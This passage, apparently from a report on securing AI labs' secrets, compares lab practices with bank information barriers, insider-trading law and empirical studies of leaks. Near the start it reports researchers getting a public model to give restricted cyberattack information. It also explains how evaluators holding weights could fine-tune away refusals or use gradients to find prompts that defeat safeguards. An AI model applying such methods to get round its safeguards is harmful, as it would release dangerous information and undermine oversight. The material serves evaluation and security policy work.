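A cloud provider can also cause a lab trouble without stealing anything. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos 5, to provide restricted information about cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with US officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, and Anthropic switched both models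 off for everyone. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow.

Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, according to Tom's Hardware, so it had little reason to harm the company. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion. When a lab decides what to share, it should expect that a partner with its own customers and government contacts will sometimes pass on what it learns.

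### What contracts can and cannot do

Labs often rely on contracts to control partners whose computers they can't monitor. A confidentiality clause defines what a partner must keep secret and lets the lab sue the partner if the secret gets out. It also gives the partner a reason to train its staff and restrict access. But a contract can't stop an employee from copying a file, and a court can't make the contents secret again once they are public.

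The deterrent also depends on the chance of getting caught. A 2% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $20,000. That might deter an employee who wants to impress friends online, if they consider the risk, but it would not deter one whose buyer was offering $5 million. A contract also binds only those who sign it, and the hackers who attacked Mercor had no agreement with Anthropic.

Contracts work better when they require things a lab can check. A lab could insist on a separate login for each named person, regular copies of the access logs and notice of any breach within a day. It could also give each partner a slightly different copy of a confidential document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

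Confidentiality terms can also do harm by preventing people from passing on warnings. In the spring of 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about Project Glasswing. His office published the letter in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). Gottheimer understood that participants had signed a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from telling other organisations about the flaws they found. He thought a large hospital with access to Mythos, for example, should be able to warn smaller hospitals that used similar software. He also urged OpenAI to allow such warnings in its own cybersecurity programme.

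Anthropic replied that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA". It said that partners had themselves asked for confidentiality because they worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers, and that it had put these protections into their agreements. Both accounts can be true, because a clause that a bank requested to protect its own secrets could also have stopped it from warning others. Quartz (2026) reported that the earlier terms required partners to keep findings inside the programme.

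In mid-May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share their findings. According to Babu, they could tell other companies' security teams, regulators, free software maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. These usually mean telling the software's maintainers first and giving them time to fix the problem.

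Anthropic should have started with these terms. Its partners had a good case for hiding flaws in their own private systems, where a warning would mostly help attackers, but a much weaker case for hiding flaws in software that thousands of other organisations also used. A contract could easily let each partner keep its own systems confidential while leaving everyone free to report flaws in shared software.

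### Giving evaluators access to weights

Volkov and colleagues think evaluators need more than the query-only access a cautious lab might give outsiders after the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, because someone who can only type questions and read answers can easily miss a dangerous ability. A model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon even though it can, and an evaluator who tries a few hundred prompts may never find one that gets the explanation.

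An evaluator with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, then test what information it can provide. The evaluator could also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output, and use them to search systematically for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Much of the research on models' inner workings also depends on gradients.

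Volkov and colleagues suggest that labs adopt the kind of secure reading room used in the intelligence, aerospace and nuclear industries. Visitors hand in their phones and bags before they enter. The walls block sound and radio signals, guards watch the entrance, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices. Inside, an evaluator could work on the weights freely. Labs could set up these rooms near the main centres of AI research or in universities, where academics who now lack access to leading models might also use the rooms.

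A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop that can't connect to a USB stick or printer. The weights stay on the lab's servers, and the laptop only displays the evaluator's work. The lab can also lock the laptop remotely if the evaluator behaves suspiciously.

An evaluator could still photograph the screen, but this would be very slow. If a screen shows 5,000 characters and each byte takes two characters, one photograph captures 2,500 bytes. Copying a 35-gigabyte model like Miqu would take 14 million photographs, or about 162 days at one per second without a break. A one-terabyte model would take nearly 13 years.

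The main drawback of a secure room is probably that it slows evaluators down. Volkov and colleagues did not know whether working in one would make people 20% less productive or ten times less. An evaluator with only three weeks before a model's release might learn more from ordinary access at a desk, and a lab could exploit this by offering the room only at the last minute.

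## How a bank's information barrier works

A large investment bank may advise one company on a secret plan to buy another while its own traders deal in the target's shares every day. Suppose a company called Alder hires a bank to help it buy Birch. Birch's shares trade at $40, and Alder plans to offer $52 a share. A trader who learned of the plan could buy 100,000 Birch shares and make $1.2 million when Alder announced its offer, at the expense of the shareholders who sold them. The plan is material nonpublic information, which means it is not yet public and would matter to an investor deciding whether to trade.

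### Why one firm may do both jobs

Governments could ban firms from combining the two businesses, but companies often want both services from the same firm. The SEC's *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures* (1990), a staff study of barriers at 23 firms, found that when a regional firm first sold a small company's shares to the public, it was usually expected to remain a lead market maker, a dealer that stands ready to buy and sell them. If the law split such firms up, some small companies might struggle to find another market maker.

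The law can treat a company as knowing whatever any of its employees knows, so the bank's traders could break the law by buying Birch shares even if none of them had heard of Alder's plan. The SEC's *Tender Offers* (1980) exempted firms whose traders didn't have the information, because nobody had misused it. In 1986 the SEC let two stock exchanges lift a ban on securities firms owning specialists (exchange dealers who could see customers' waiting orders), provided that barriers kept those orders from the firms' other traders.

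If the bank stopped trading Birch shares, people might suspect a takeover. Say the bank trades shares in 1,000 companies and is secretly working on takeovers of 20. If it stopped trading those 20 and another 20 for unrelated reasons, an observer would put the chance that any one of the 40 was a takeover target at 50%, up from 2%.

This arrangement can cost customers money. A broker might advise a customer to sell Birch at $40 while the firm's bankers know about the $52 offer. The SEC suggested that firms might need to warn customers that they would not always benefit from everything the firm knew.

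### Keeping the takeover secret

The bankers advising Alder are on the private side, whose staff may hold confidential client information. Staff on the public side trade, sell or publish research without that information. When Alder first explains its plan, the bankers tell the control room, the compliance team that tracks which information is confidential, approves exceptions to the barrier and monitors trading.

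Bankers should tell the control room about a deal promptly. Some firms waited until the client signed an engagement letter, which worried the SEC staff because bankers often learn of the deal well before then. Until the control room knows about the deal, it has no reason to look closely at trades in Birch.

The control room uses lists to decide which trades to examine and which to stop.

| List | Who sees it | Effect on trading |
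|---|---|---|
| Watch list | Compliance and a few senior people | Most trading continues, but compliance reviews it |
| Restricted list | Staff throughout the firm | The firm and its employees generally stop trading the shares, and brokers stop recommending them |
| Rumour list, at some firms | Compliance | Compliance looks back for suspicious trades before a deal was announced or rumoured, even if another firm advised on it |

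Birch goes on the watch list first. Compliance staff typically look back over the previous 5 to 30 business days of trading, then check each day's trades the next day. If an employee in an unrelated department buys a few Birch shares, compliance staff usually do nothing unless they see a pattern or a link to someone who knows about the deal. A few regional firms cancelled such trades without explanation, but the SEC staff thought this would probably reveal the secret.

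Traders who know nothing about the deal can mostly keep trading. Market makers still quote prices for Birch, though some firms tell them only to respond to customers' orders and not to build up a position. Risk arbitrage is more dangerous, because these traders bet the firm's money on takeovers. Some firms told their arbitrage traders nothing about the deal and let them trade. Others told them to stop, or gave them one chance to sell what they held, since a company could stay on the watch list for a year or more. The SEC staff thought freezing arbitrage trading was prudent. That is probably right, because arbitrage traders are best placed to profit from a leak, even though a freeze gives them a hint.

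The bank also keeps the two sides physically apart. Its bankers work behind key-card doors, use code names for deals, and store documents where only named members of the deal team can open them. The law firm Proskauer, summarising a 2012 SEC staff report, lists newer precautions such as blocking downloads to removable storage and turning off autocomplete for email addresses. Firms often check who has opened confidential files, according to the SEC.

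Lawyers disagreed about whether separation was enough. In the 1970s Lipton and Mazur argued in *The Chinese Wall* that a firm should also use restricted lists and stop recommending the shares of companies it had secrets about. They doubted that courts or ordinary investors would trust a barrier alone. Another lawyer, Leonard Chazen, thought a barrier was enough. The SEC later let each firm choose its own combination of measures, but noted that many firms were reluctant to put a company on a restricted list early because the investment community treated the list as a "tip-sheet". The watch list is a sensible compromise, although it only helps catch people after they have traded.

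### Wall crossings

The bankers may need help from a research analyst who has followed Birch for ten years. If they try to hide the purpose of their questions, an analyst who has heard rumours about Birch will guess it. The SEC staff found that disguising questions in this way routinely failed.

A bank can instead approve and record a wall crossing, which gives a public-side employee or outside investor confidential information and the restrictions that come with it. An analyst who crosses the wall counts as a temporary member of the banking department, so the control room watches their trading more closely. In a joint memo with the New York Stock Exchange, NASD (1991), then the main self-regulatory body for American brokers, required firms to record the employee's name, their department, the date, the company involved and who asked for the crossing.

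Analysts who have been wall-crossed (given inside information) can't discuss Birch as freely as before, and their sudden silence may suggest that they have such information. Firms therefore kept them away from the public or told them to give neutral answers.

Research about to be published is even harder to handle. An analyst who doesn't know about the deal may be about to advise customers to sell Birch, while the bankers know that the advice is wrong. Most firms in the SEC staff's study delayed or withdrew such reports, sometimes pretending that the compliance reviewer was busy. Two firms refused to interfere and would publish a report they knew was wrong. This protected the secret but harmed customers who trusted the research, which seems a poor choice when the firms could have delayed the report.

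Outside investors can cross the wall too. If Alder needs to raise money for the purchase, the bank might approach a pension fund before the announcement. It first asks, without naming Alder, whether the fund is willing to receive confidential information and stop trading the affected shares. The fund can refuse, and many do when a deal might prevent them from trading the shares for weeks. If it agrees, the bank records the agreement and explains the deal, often only shortly before the announcement.

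### Senior managers and the announcement

The chief executive and a few other senior people sit above the barrier, because someone has to manage the whole firm. They might need to approve a $5 billion loan to Alder and also know how much Birch stock the traders hold. The bank can still defend its trades under Rule 14e-3, the SEC rule on takeover offers, if these managers know the secret, as long as their authority over trading is purely supervisory. If an executive personally decides to buy Birch shares, the bank loses that defence.

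A manager can influence a trader without giving an order, for example by asking why the firm owns so little Birch. According to Proskauer, some firms didn't monitor these managers or record what they were told, though many of them oversaw sales and trading. A firm that logs a junior analyst's crossing should also log the chief executive's access.

When the deal is about to become public, the control room moves Birch to the restricted list, and brokers can no longer recommend the stock. In the SEC staff's 1990 study, most firms marked restricted shares with an "R" on brokers' screens and made little attempt to keep the list secret. Firms generally cancelled trades that broke the restrictions.

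After Alder announces its offer, anyone can trade on that news. But the bankers may still know that Alder is willing to pay $58 if a rival appears. The control room should therefore keep monitoring Birch, and keep the restrictions on the analyst and the pension fund, until the bank has no more confidential information about the deal.

### American law

Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires every American broker-dealer to put in writing, keep up and enforce policies against the misuse of material nonpublic information. The policies must be "reasonably designed" for the kind of business the firm does. Congress passed the requirement in 1988 as Section 15(f) and later renumbered it.

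A firm can break this law by failing to enforce its barriers, even if nobody makes an improper trade. Day describes a small broker, Sidoti, that had written barriers but broke the law because its procedures were not designed to enforce them. The 1988 law also made a firm liable for an employee's insider trading if its failure to maintain or enforce its policies contributed substantially to the offence. The maximum penalty was $1 million or three times the profit, whichever was greater. For the $1.2 million trade in Birch, it would have been $3.6 million.

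Rule 14e-3 covers tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. The SEC adopted it in 1980, six months after the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, an employee of a financial printer. He had deduced the names of takeover targets from confidential information he saw at work and bought their shares. The Court held that merely possessing such information did not create a duty to disclose it. Under the new rule, anyone who has material information about a tender offer, and knows or should know that it came from the bidder or the target, must make it public or refrain from trading.

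A bank that traded Birch shares while advising Alder on a tender offer has a defence if it can prove both that the people who decided to trade didn't know the secret and that it had reasonable policies to stop them from trading on it. The SEC warned that both points would be harder to prove if the bank had been trading with its own money. Since 2000, another SEC rule, 10b5-1, has given firms a similar defence in other insider-trading cases.

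### Insider lists in Britain and the European Union

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept in amended form after Brexit, uses the term "inside information". ACA's *Public Private or Private Private Info Barriers MNPI* quotes the definition, which covers precise, non-public information that concerns a company or its securities and would probably significantly affect the price of those securities. As in America, a firm has a defence if it had effective arrangements to keep the information from whoever decided to trade, and nobody who had it influenced the decision.

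The regulation also requires insider lists, which American law does not. A company with traded securities must list everyone working for it who has access to a particular piece of inside information, and its advisers must keep their own lists. Each entry gives the person's identity, why they have access, and the date and time they got it. People who always have access because of their job, such as a finance director, can go in a separate section for permanent insiders. Firms must take reasonable steps to get everyone on the list to acknowledge their legal duties in writing, and must keep the list for at least five years.

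If Birch's price jumped the week before the announcement, the regulator could ask for the lists and compare the names with trading records. A bank can also use the lists to count how many people know each secret. But the lists don't stop anyone from talking, and a list of 400 names may be useful mainly as evidence that the bank told too many people.

European rules also set out how a bank can approach outside investors in a process called a market sounding. The bank gets the investor's consent before passing on inside information, warns them not to trade on it or repeat it, and tells them when it stops being inside information.

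### Barriers built for a single occasion

British judges have been sceptical of barriers that a firm puts up in a hurry. The leading case, usually cited as *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), concerned the accounting firm KPMG. A total of 168 people there worked for Prince Jefri, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, between 1996 and 1998, and learned a great deal about what he owned and where. In July 1998, less than two months after that work ended, Brunei's state investment agency hired KPMG to trace money that had left its funds while the prince was chairman. KPMG did not tell him or ask for his consent.

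KPMG took considerable care with its information barrier, according to the House of Lords' judgment in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). It kept anyone who had confidential information about the prince off the new project, used separate servers and deleted its electronic files on his case. Most of the new work took place in Brunei, and the London team had a restricted room in a different building from the forensic accounting department. KPMG's solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project. They also tried to contact everyone who had worked for the prince, but could not trace 23 people who had left the firm.

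The Lords, then Britain's highest court, stopped KPMG from doing the work. They held that a firm in this position must show there is no real risk of disclosure, including by accident. Lord Hope reasoned that a former client may find it very difficult to prove afterwards how the information got out and who received it.

The Lords did not rule out barriers altogether (The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report*, 1999). But Lord Millett said a barrier should be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm" (Accountancy Age's *Big Five*, 1999). He contrasted KPMG's arrangements with those in financial services, where good practice required permanent ones (CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls*, 1999). KPMG had put its barrier inside a single department of just over 100 people, who were used to working together and would do so again on other cases.

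Three months later, Mr Justice Laddie of the England and Wales High Court considered another one-off barrier in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). An accountancy firm was helping investors sue a rival firm, then announced plans to merge with that rival. Laddie took Lord Millett to mean only that permanent barriers are more likely to work than improvised ones. This seems the better reading. Under it, a barrier's age is evidence of how well it will work, but a judge can still accept a new one that is strict enough.

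The Lords' test is much harder to meet than Section 15(g), which requires only reasonable policies. A lab is more like KPMG than a bank if it creates a compartment for one project inside a research department whose members have lunch together.

### Why banks have an easier task

Most of a bank's deal secrets expire within months. Once Alder announces its offer, a leak of the plan can no longer do harm. If 100 people know about the deal and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak over three months is about 2.5%. A research method known to the same number of people for five years would have a 39% chance of leaking.

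Misusing a deal secret also usually requires a trade. A banker who tells a friend about Birch has broken the rules, but other investors lose money only if someone buys or sells. The trade leaves a record of the account, time and price, which compliance staff can compare with the watch list even if they never overheard the conversation.

A researcher who takes a secret method to a rival lab makes no such trade. The rival's next model may improve, but the rival could have found the method independently, and the first lab can't inspect the rival's code to find out.

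## How much information gets through bank barriers

Economists use trading records to look for leaks through bank barriers. They check whether a bank's traders, or funds in the same financial group, make unusually large profits on shares in the bank's clients just before news comes out. If they do, and neither luck nor skill explains it, information has probably crossed the barrier.

### Abnormal returns

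A share may rise only because the whole market rose, so researchers subtract the market's return. If R is the return on a share and M is the return on the market over the same days, the abnormal return is

A = R − M

Suppose a German manufacturer warns that its profits will be low. Over the three days around the warning, its shares fall from €50 to €46, or 8%, while the DAX, the main index of German shares, falls 2%, so the abnormal return is −6%. A bank that sold 10,000 shares beforehand avoided a loss of €40,000, of which €30,000 came from the news and €10,000 from the fall in the market.

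One well-timed trade could be luck, so researchers need many trades and something to compare them with. Suppose a bank buys shares before 60 of 100 pieces of good news about its clients, but before only 50 of 100 pieces of good news about similar companies that aren't clients. General trading skill can't explain that difference. If other banks buy before only 50 of the same 100 client announcements, the news wasn't obvious to everyone either.

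### German banks and their borrowers

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, where banks lend to companies and may also trade those companies' shares with their own money. Borrowers tell their lenders about plans and problems before the public hears of them, so the banks need barriers between their lending and trading staff.

*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2026) tested these barriers by joining two official databases that supervisors had never linked. One records every trade by banks with a German licence, and the other records their large loans. The researchers analysed about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as profit announcements and takeovers, at 618 listed companies between 2012 and 2017. They counted a bank as a company's main lender if it was the largest lender or provided at least a quarter of the company's loans. They compared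 the main lender's trades in that company before an event with other banks' trades before the same event, and with the main lender's own trades in other companies in the same industry.

A company's main lenders bought an extra 0.20 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of its shares in the two weeks before unscheduled good news, such as a surprise profit forecast, and sold an extra 0.07 basis points before unscheduled bad news. The extra purchases came to only about €44,000 at a company worth €2.2 billion, the sample average. The extra buying was just 0.03 basis points before good news of all kinds, including scheduled announcements. A skilled analyst should find scheduled news easier to predict, so the larger purchases before unscheduled news suggest inside information.

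Haselmann and colleagues valued the banks' holdings every day and found that main lenders made about €400,000 more per quarter on each borrower's shares than on another company's shares. The figure rose to about €800,000 when they compared the same bank and company with and without a loan, although this estimate is less certain. A main lender had 11 such borrowers on average, so these small positions added up to roughly €4 million to €9 million in extra profit a quarter. Trading in other companies' shares made no profit on average.

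The share of well-timed trades gives a rough idea of how often information got through. A bank that traded at random would take the right side before an event and reverse its position afterwards 25% of the time. Around unscheduled news that moved the price by more than 2%, banks that weren't main lenders managed this in 25.8% of cases. Being the main lender added 6.2 percentage points, for a total of 32%. Suppose that a trading desk always gets it right when it has the secret, and otherwise does no better than a bank without a loan. If the secret reaches the desk before a fraction q of these events, then

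0.258 + q(1 − 0.258) = 0.320

This makes q about 8%, or one event in twelve. The true fraction would be higher if traders sometimes misread or ignored what they learned. On the same assumptions, about three in four of the main lenders' well-timed trades were due to luck, so a compliance officer can't identify a leak from the timing of one trade. An investigator would need about 400 trades to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small by the usual statistical standard.

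The main rival explanation, that banks lend to companies they understand and therefore trade those companies' shares well, does not easily explain all of Haselmann and colleagues' results. They found no significant advantage after a loan ended, whereas knowledge of a company should fade slowly. The effect was about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when the borrower had just handed over information. They also studied events involving a borrower and an unrelated company, such as a merger. The lender was about 20 percentage points more likely to make a well-timed trade in the unrelated company's shares around that event, but did no better than other banks around the same company's other news.

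A loan officer might have told a trader directly. Haselmann and colleagues also suspect a less direct route through risk managers, who can see both sides of the barrier because regulators want someone to look at the bank's loans and trading positions together. If risk managers learn that a borrower is about to announce good news while the traders are betting against its shares, they may cut the traders' limit, and the traders can guess why. Main lenders tended to close such bets before good news. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since a tip from a loan officer would lead to the same trades.

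Some of the trading looks deliberate. Main lenders built their well-timed positions through many small trades, and a bank began trading a company's shares this way when it became the company's main lender. Main lenders had no detectable advantage before events that moved the price by more than 10%. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions in the German regulator's annual reports involved events of that size. Haselmann and colleagues think the banks were avoiding attention. That is plausible, but the banks may also have used small trades because they move the price less, and barriers may work better for the biggest secrets because compliance staff watch them most closely.

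Other traders seem to have suspected that information was getting through the barriers. In private deals, where each side knows who the other is, main lenders got worse prices on their borrowers' shares than other banks did at almost the same moment. The difference was 22–23% of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

### Affiliated funds, investors and brokers

A bank's confidential information can also reach mutual funds in the same group. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, found that after a bank made a loan, its affiliated funds increased their stakes in the borrower by far more than unaffiliated funds did. The affiliated funds also tended to buy shares that went on to do well and sell those that did badly. Massa and Rehman found this mostly in funds near the bank, and in young, small and poorly performing fund families, and concluded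 that the information probably travelled between acquaintances. However, a fund manager who works near a bank may also work near its borrowers, and could hear about them without the bank's help.

Lenders often share a large loan, and many of them are investment funds and insurers that also own shares. A borrower that wants to change the interest rate usually has to explain its finances to all of them on a private call. Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, used regulatory filings to identify investors who took part in such renegotiations. These investors' later trades in the borrower's shares outperformed other managers' trades, and their own trades in other shares, by about 5.4% a year, or 0.45% a month.

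The estimate is sensitive to the method, since Ivashina and Sun (2007) had put it at 8.8% in an early draft. The draft also relied on databases of institutions' reported shareholdings, which don't show the exact day of each trade. It found that investors who held both a company's loans and its shares earned 0.98% a year more on their whole share portfolio than comparable investors, a difference Ivashina and Sun described as similar in size to Massa and Rehman's effect. These investors had received the information legitimately, and their internal barriers consisted mostly of written procedures. The results are therefore better evidence about weak barriers than about the physical and organisational separation inside a large bank.

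Banks can also protect themselves by buying credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay its debts. If banks buy swaps because of something a borrower told them in confidence, the price of the swaps should rise before the borrower's shares fall. Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider trading in credit derivatives*, found this pattern for 79 American companies between 2001 and 2004, but only for bad news. It was stronger for companies with more banks, as one would expect if each extra insider adds to the risk of a leak. They had no records of who bought the swaps, so they could not trace a price change to any particular bank.

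Bilan, Ongena and Pancaro (2023) matched such records for European swaps with loans. They found that dealers charged a company's lenders less than other buyers, although they had expected that dealers might charge lenders more for fear that they knew something. After selling to lenders, dealers set better prices for everyone else. The dealers were apparently willing to give a discount in return for a hint about the borrower, so a trade can reveal some confidential information even if nobody mentions it.

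Brokers know what their customers are about to buy or sell. Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2017), in *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, examined funds that had to sell large holdings quickly. The brokers' best clients tended to sell the same shares at the start and buy them back when prices began to recover. According to the paper, this earned them at least 50 basis points over ten days, or $50,000 on a $10 million position, and almost doubled the distressed fund's costs of selling. The best clients may also be the quickest to notice a falling price, which would account for some of the early selling, but brokers have an obvious motive to reward the customers who pay them most with this information.

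### Studies that found little leakage

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, found little sign that American investment banks leaked information to their clients. There was little evidence that clients traded profitably on tips before takeovers the banks were advising on, or in the shares of companies the banks lent to or helped to raise money. The study used data on trades through each broker between 1997 and 2002, which are more precise than the quarterly holdings used in many other studies.

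The result from Griffin and colleagues is strong evidence that banks do not routinely hand secrets to favoured clients, but the researchers also concluded that institutions are reluctant to use inside information in ways that others can trace. A client with a tip from one bank could place the order with another bank or pass the tip to a friend, and a search for connected trades would probably miss both.

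The performance of bank-owned funds is also evidence against large leaks. *Asset Management and Investment Banking (Digest Summary)* (Emory 2013) describes a comparison of funds run by investment banks with funds run by other financial groups between 1990 and 2008. Ownership by an investment bank lowered a fund's risk-adjusted return by 46 basis points a year. Funds that regularly received valuable secrets should have done better. However, a bank may also push its funds to buy shares to help its clients, and the cost of those purchases could hide the gains from leaks.

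In *Asset Management within Commercial Banking Groups*, Ferreira, Matos and Pires found no relation between the performance of American bank-affiliated funds and the paper's measures of conflicts with the lending side. This is consistent with barriers keeping lenders and fund managers apart, at least on average, but it doesn't rule out leaks at a few banks.

The evidence on research analysts is more ambiguous. *Chinese Walls in German Banks* (Lehar and Randl, 2006) studied German analysts' profit forecasts from 1994 to 2001, including forecasts for companies in which the analyst's own bank had a strategic interest. It found signs that analysts were balancing their employer's interests against their own careers, so the barrier had not made them fully independent. But an analyst can skew a forecast to please the bank without learning any secret, because everyone at the bank may know which companies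 matter to it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Whose trades | Secret | Data | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haselmann and colleagues | Banks' own | Borrowers' news | Individual trades | Yes |
| Massa and Rehman | Funds in the lender's group | Borrowers' news | Funds' holdings | Yes |
| Ivashina and Sun | Investors who hold loans | Loan renegotiations | Investors' holdings | Yes |
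| Acharya and Johnson | Unknown | Borrowers in trouble | Market prices | Yes, for bad news |
| Barbon and colleagues | Brokers' best clients | Another client's sales | Individual trades | Yes |
| Griffin and colleagues | Investment banks' clients | Takeovers, share issues and loans | Trades through each broker | Very little |

Griffin and colleagues argued that their more precise data cast doubt on studies of quarterly holdings. This was a fair criticism in 2012, but it can't explain away the German result, because Haselmann and colleagues had even better data and found leaks.

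The more likely explanation is that the researchers examined trades by different parties. A bank that trades for itself keeps the profit and doesn't need to tell any outsider. To profit from a client's trade, it has to trust the client with evidence of a crime and collect some favour in return. Haselmann and colleagues also found extra buying before takeovers, so the difference isn't simply that banks guard takeover secrets better than loan secrets.

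How much leaks also depends on the country and period. German companies traditionally have close ties with a main bank, so lenders hold a lot of private information that could leak. In the United States, the Volcker Rule, adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, bans banks with insured deposits from most trading for their own profit. American banks can still trade to serve customers, but the German profits would be a poor estimate of what American banks make from leaked information.

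Information may also leak indirectly. Haselmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study of takeovers, which found that German banks passed information to other banks they shared loans with. A researcher who checked only the adviser's own trades, or only its clients' trades, would miss this.

### Insider trading that nobody prosecutes

Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, estimated how much insider trading goes undetected in the United States. They collected 453 cases that the authorities had prosecuted over takeovers and quarterly profit announcements between 1996 and 2016. The difficulty is that prosecutions depend on two unknowns. If V is the chance that insider trading precedes an announcement, and D is the chance that the authorities detect and prosecute it, the share of announcements that lead to a prosecution is

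V × D

A prosecution rate of 2.7% could mean that insiders trade before 20% of takeovers and the authorities catch about 14% of those cases. It could equally mean that insiders trade before 5% of takeovers and the authorities catch 54%.

To separate the two, Patel and Putniņš looked for things that affect one chance but not the other. An insider can't know in advance exactly how prices and trading volumes will move just before the announcement, or how many cases prosecutors will bring the following year, so these can affect whether someone gets caught but not the decision to trade. The number of advisers on a takeover affects the chance that someone trades, but not the chance of getting caught, because it changes how many people could leak or trade. Patel and Putniņš then found the combination of V and D that best fitted the pattern of prosecutions.

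| Announcement | Chance of insider trading | Chance of detection and prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 19.8% (16.2% to 22.8%) | 13.8% (12.0% to 15.8%) |
| Quarterly profits | 5.1% (3.1% to 8.9%) | 14.3% (11.1% to 16.6%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. By these estimates, insider trading occurs before one in five takeovers, and there are about seven cases for each one prosecuted. Patel and Putniņš give a more cautious figure of at least four times as many cases as prosecutions.

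The intervals make the estimates look more certain than they are, because they don't account for errors in the model's assumptions. The weakest assumption is probably the one about unusual prices and volumes. Insiders can cause these by trading, so a spike may be a sign of the crime as well as help the authorities catch it. Patel and Putniņš got similar results with other sets of variables, which is reassuring. They also counted trading by company executives, lawyers and anyone else with a tip, so only part of the total reflects failures of bank barriers.

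### Tighter rules and prosecutions

If barriers matter, stricter ones should reduce leaks. Germany's Bank Separation Act of 2013 required banks with large trading operations to move some of their own-account trading into a separate subsidiary by July 2016. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after it. However, the law aimed to protect deposits from trading losses, not to keep secrets, and it had many exceptions. It also left risk management centralized, which they suspected was how information leaked. Their data end in 2017, too soon after the deadline to draw a firm conclusion.

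Punishment may have worked better. According to Patel and Putniņš, insider trading became more common between 1996 and 2007, then less common after 2010, when the SEC began paying people who reported it. The chance of detecting insider trading on profit announcements reached as much as 30% by 2016. The payments probably helped, but the SEC's resources also grew during this period, and there were well-publicised prosecutions.

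Betzer, Gider and Limbach (2022) found in *Do Financial Advisors Matter for M&A Pre-Announcement Returns?* that abnormal returns just before takeover announcements were persistently higher with some advising banks than with others, which suggests that some banks leak more. After the SEC accused an adviser's senior staff of insider trading, prices rose less before its later deals were announced. The scandal could also have changed which clients hired the bank, so the earlier and later deals may not be comparable. But if the smaller rise does reflect fewer leaks, a bank can reduce its leaks considerably without a change in the law.

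### Why labs have no comparable record

Theft from a lab leaves no trades to analyse, and a rival lab's progress is a poor substitute. Haselmann and colleagues had a baseline for comparison because they knew that random trading would look well-timed 25% of the time. Labs have no such baseline, because nobody knows how often one lab would match another's discovery by chance.

Faster improvement at a lab after it hires a competitor's researchers would be weak evidence that they shared secrets, because good researchers can improve a lab's models while keeping every secret. There are also too few known cases. Patel and Putniņš had 453 prosecutions to work with, while Linwei Ding's is one of very few convictions for taking an AI company's secrets.

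The takeover figures allow a rough estimate of p, the chance in the earlier leak formula that one insider misuses a secret. If 100 people know about a typical takeover and insider trading occurs before 19.8% of takeovers, p is about 0.22% per deal. With 500 people, it is about 0.04%. If each deal stays secret for three months, the yearly rates are roughly 0.9% and 0.2%. Both are far above the 0.02% that Grimes estimated for the FBI's unsound forensic methods, the highest rate in that study. This makes sense because an insider trader hopes to profit undetected, whereas Grimes studied insiders who exposed a secret to the public.

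A lab can't assume these rates apply to it. An engineer can't sell copied weights through an ordinary brokerage account, so fewer people may be tempted. But a researcher can profit from a secret method by taking a well-paid job at a rival. The takeover rates also leave out careless talk that nobody traded on, and those leaks may harm a lab just as much.

Some lab secrets affect share prices. An employee who has seen excellent test results for an unreleased model could buy shares in the lab's publicly traded parent company, if it has one, or in a company that supplies its chips. Economists could look for abnormal returns before model releases, as they do before takeovers. A clear pattern would suggest that evaluation results were leaking, but the absence of one would not be evidence either way about whether the weights were secure.

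## How bank barriers are breached

Trading records can show that information got through a barrier, but rarely who passed it on or how. Regulators can demand emails, phone recordings and login records, so their cases show more about how breaches happen. American regulators can also punish a firm for weak barriers alone, so a penalty doesn't always mean someone misused a secret.

### Access that is too broad

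Virtu Americas, an American broker, carried out share orders for large institutions and also traded with its own money. It told customers that it kept the two businesses apart. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) sued, alleging that from January 2018 to April 2019 practically anyone at the firm, including those trading with its money, could open a database of the institutions' completed trades. According to the complaint, they needed only one of two generic usernames and passwords, which staff shared freely.

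Information about completed trades is valuable because big investors often spread an order over several days. If a fund buys 400,000 shares on Monday, a trader who sees the record can guess that the fund will want more on Tuesday and can buy first.

According to the SEC, this database lacked the obvious control of giving each employee a personal login with access based on their job. The alleged flaw resembles the missing permission check that let contractors reach Mythos Preview.

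The parent company, Virtu Financial (2023), called the access hypothetical. It said the gap opened while it was moving an acquired firm's records into a common database, and that it found the problem itself and told SEC examiners during a routine examination in 2019. It also said that none of the 30,000 documents it handed over showed improper use. This is limited reassurance, because the log of a shared account usually shows that somebody opened a record but not who. The SEC alleged that Virtu identified the weakness in August 2018 but took until April 2019 to fix it, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025).

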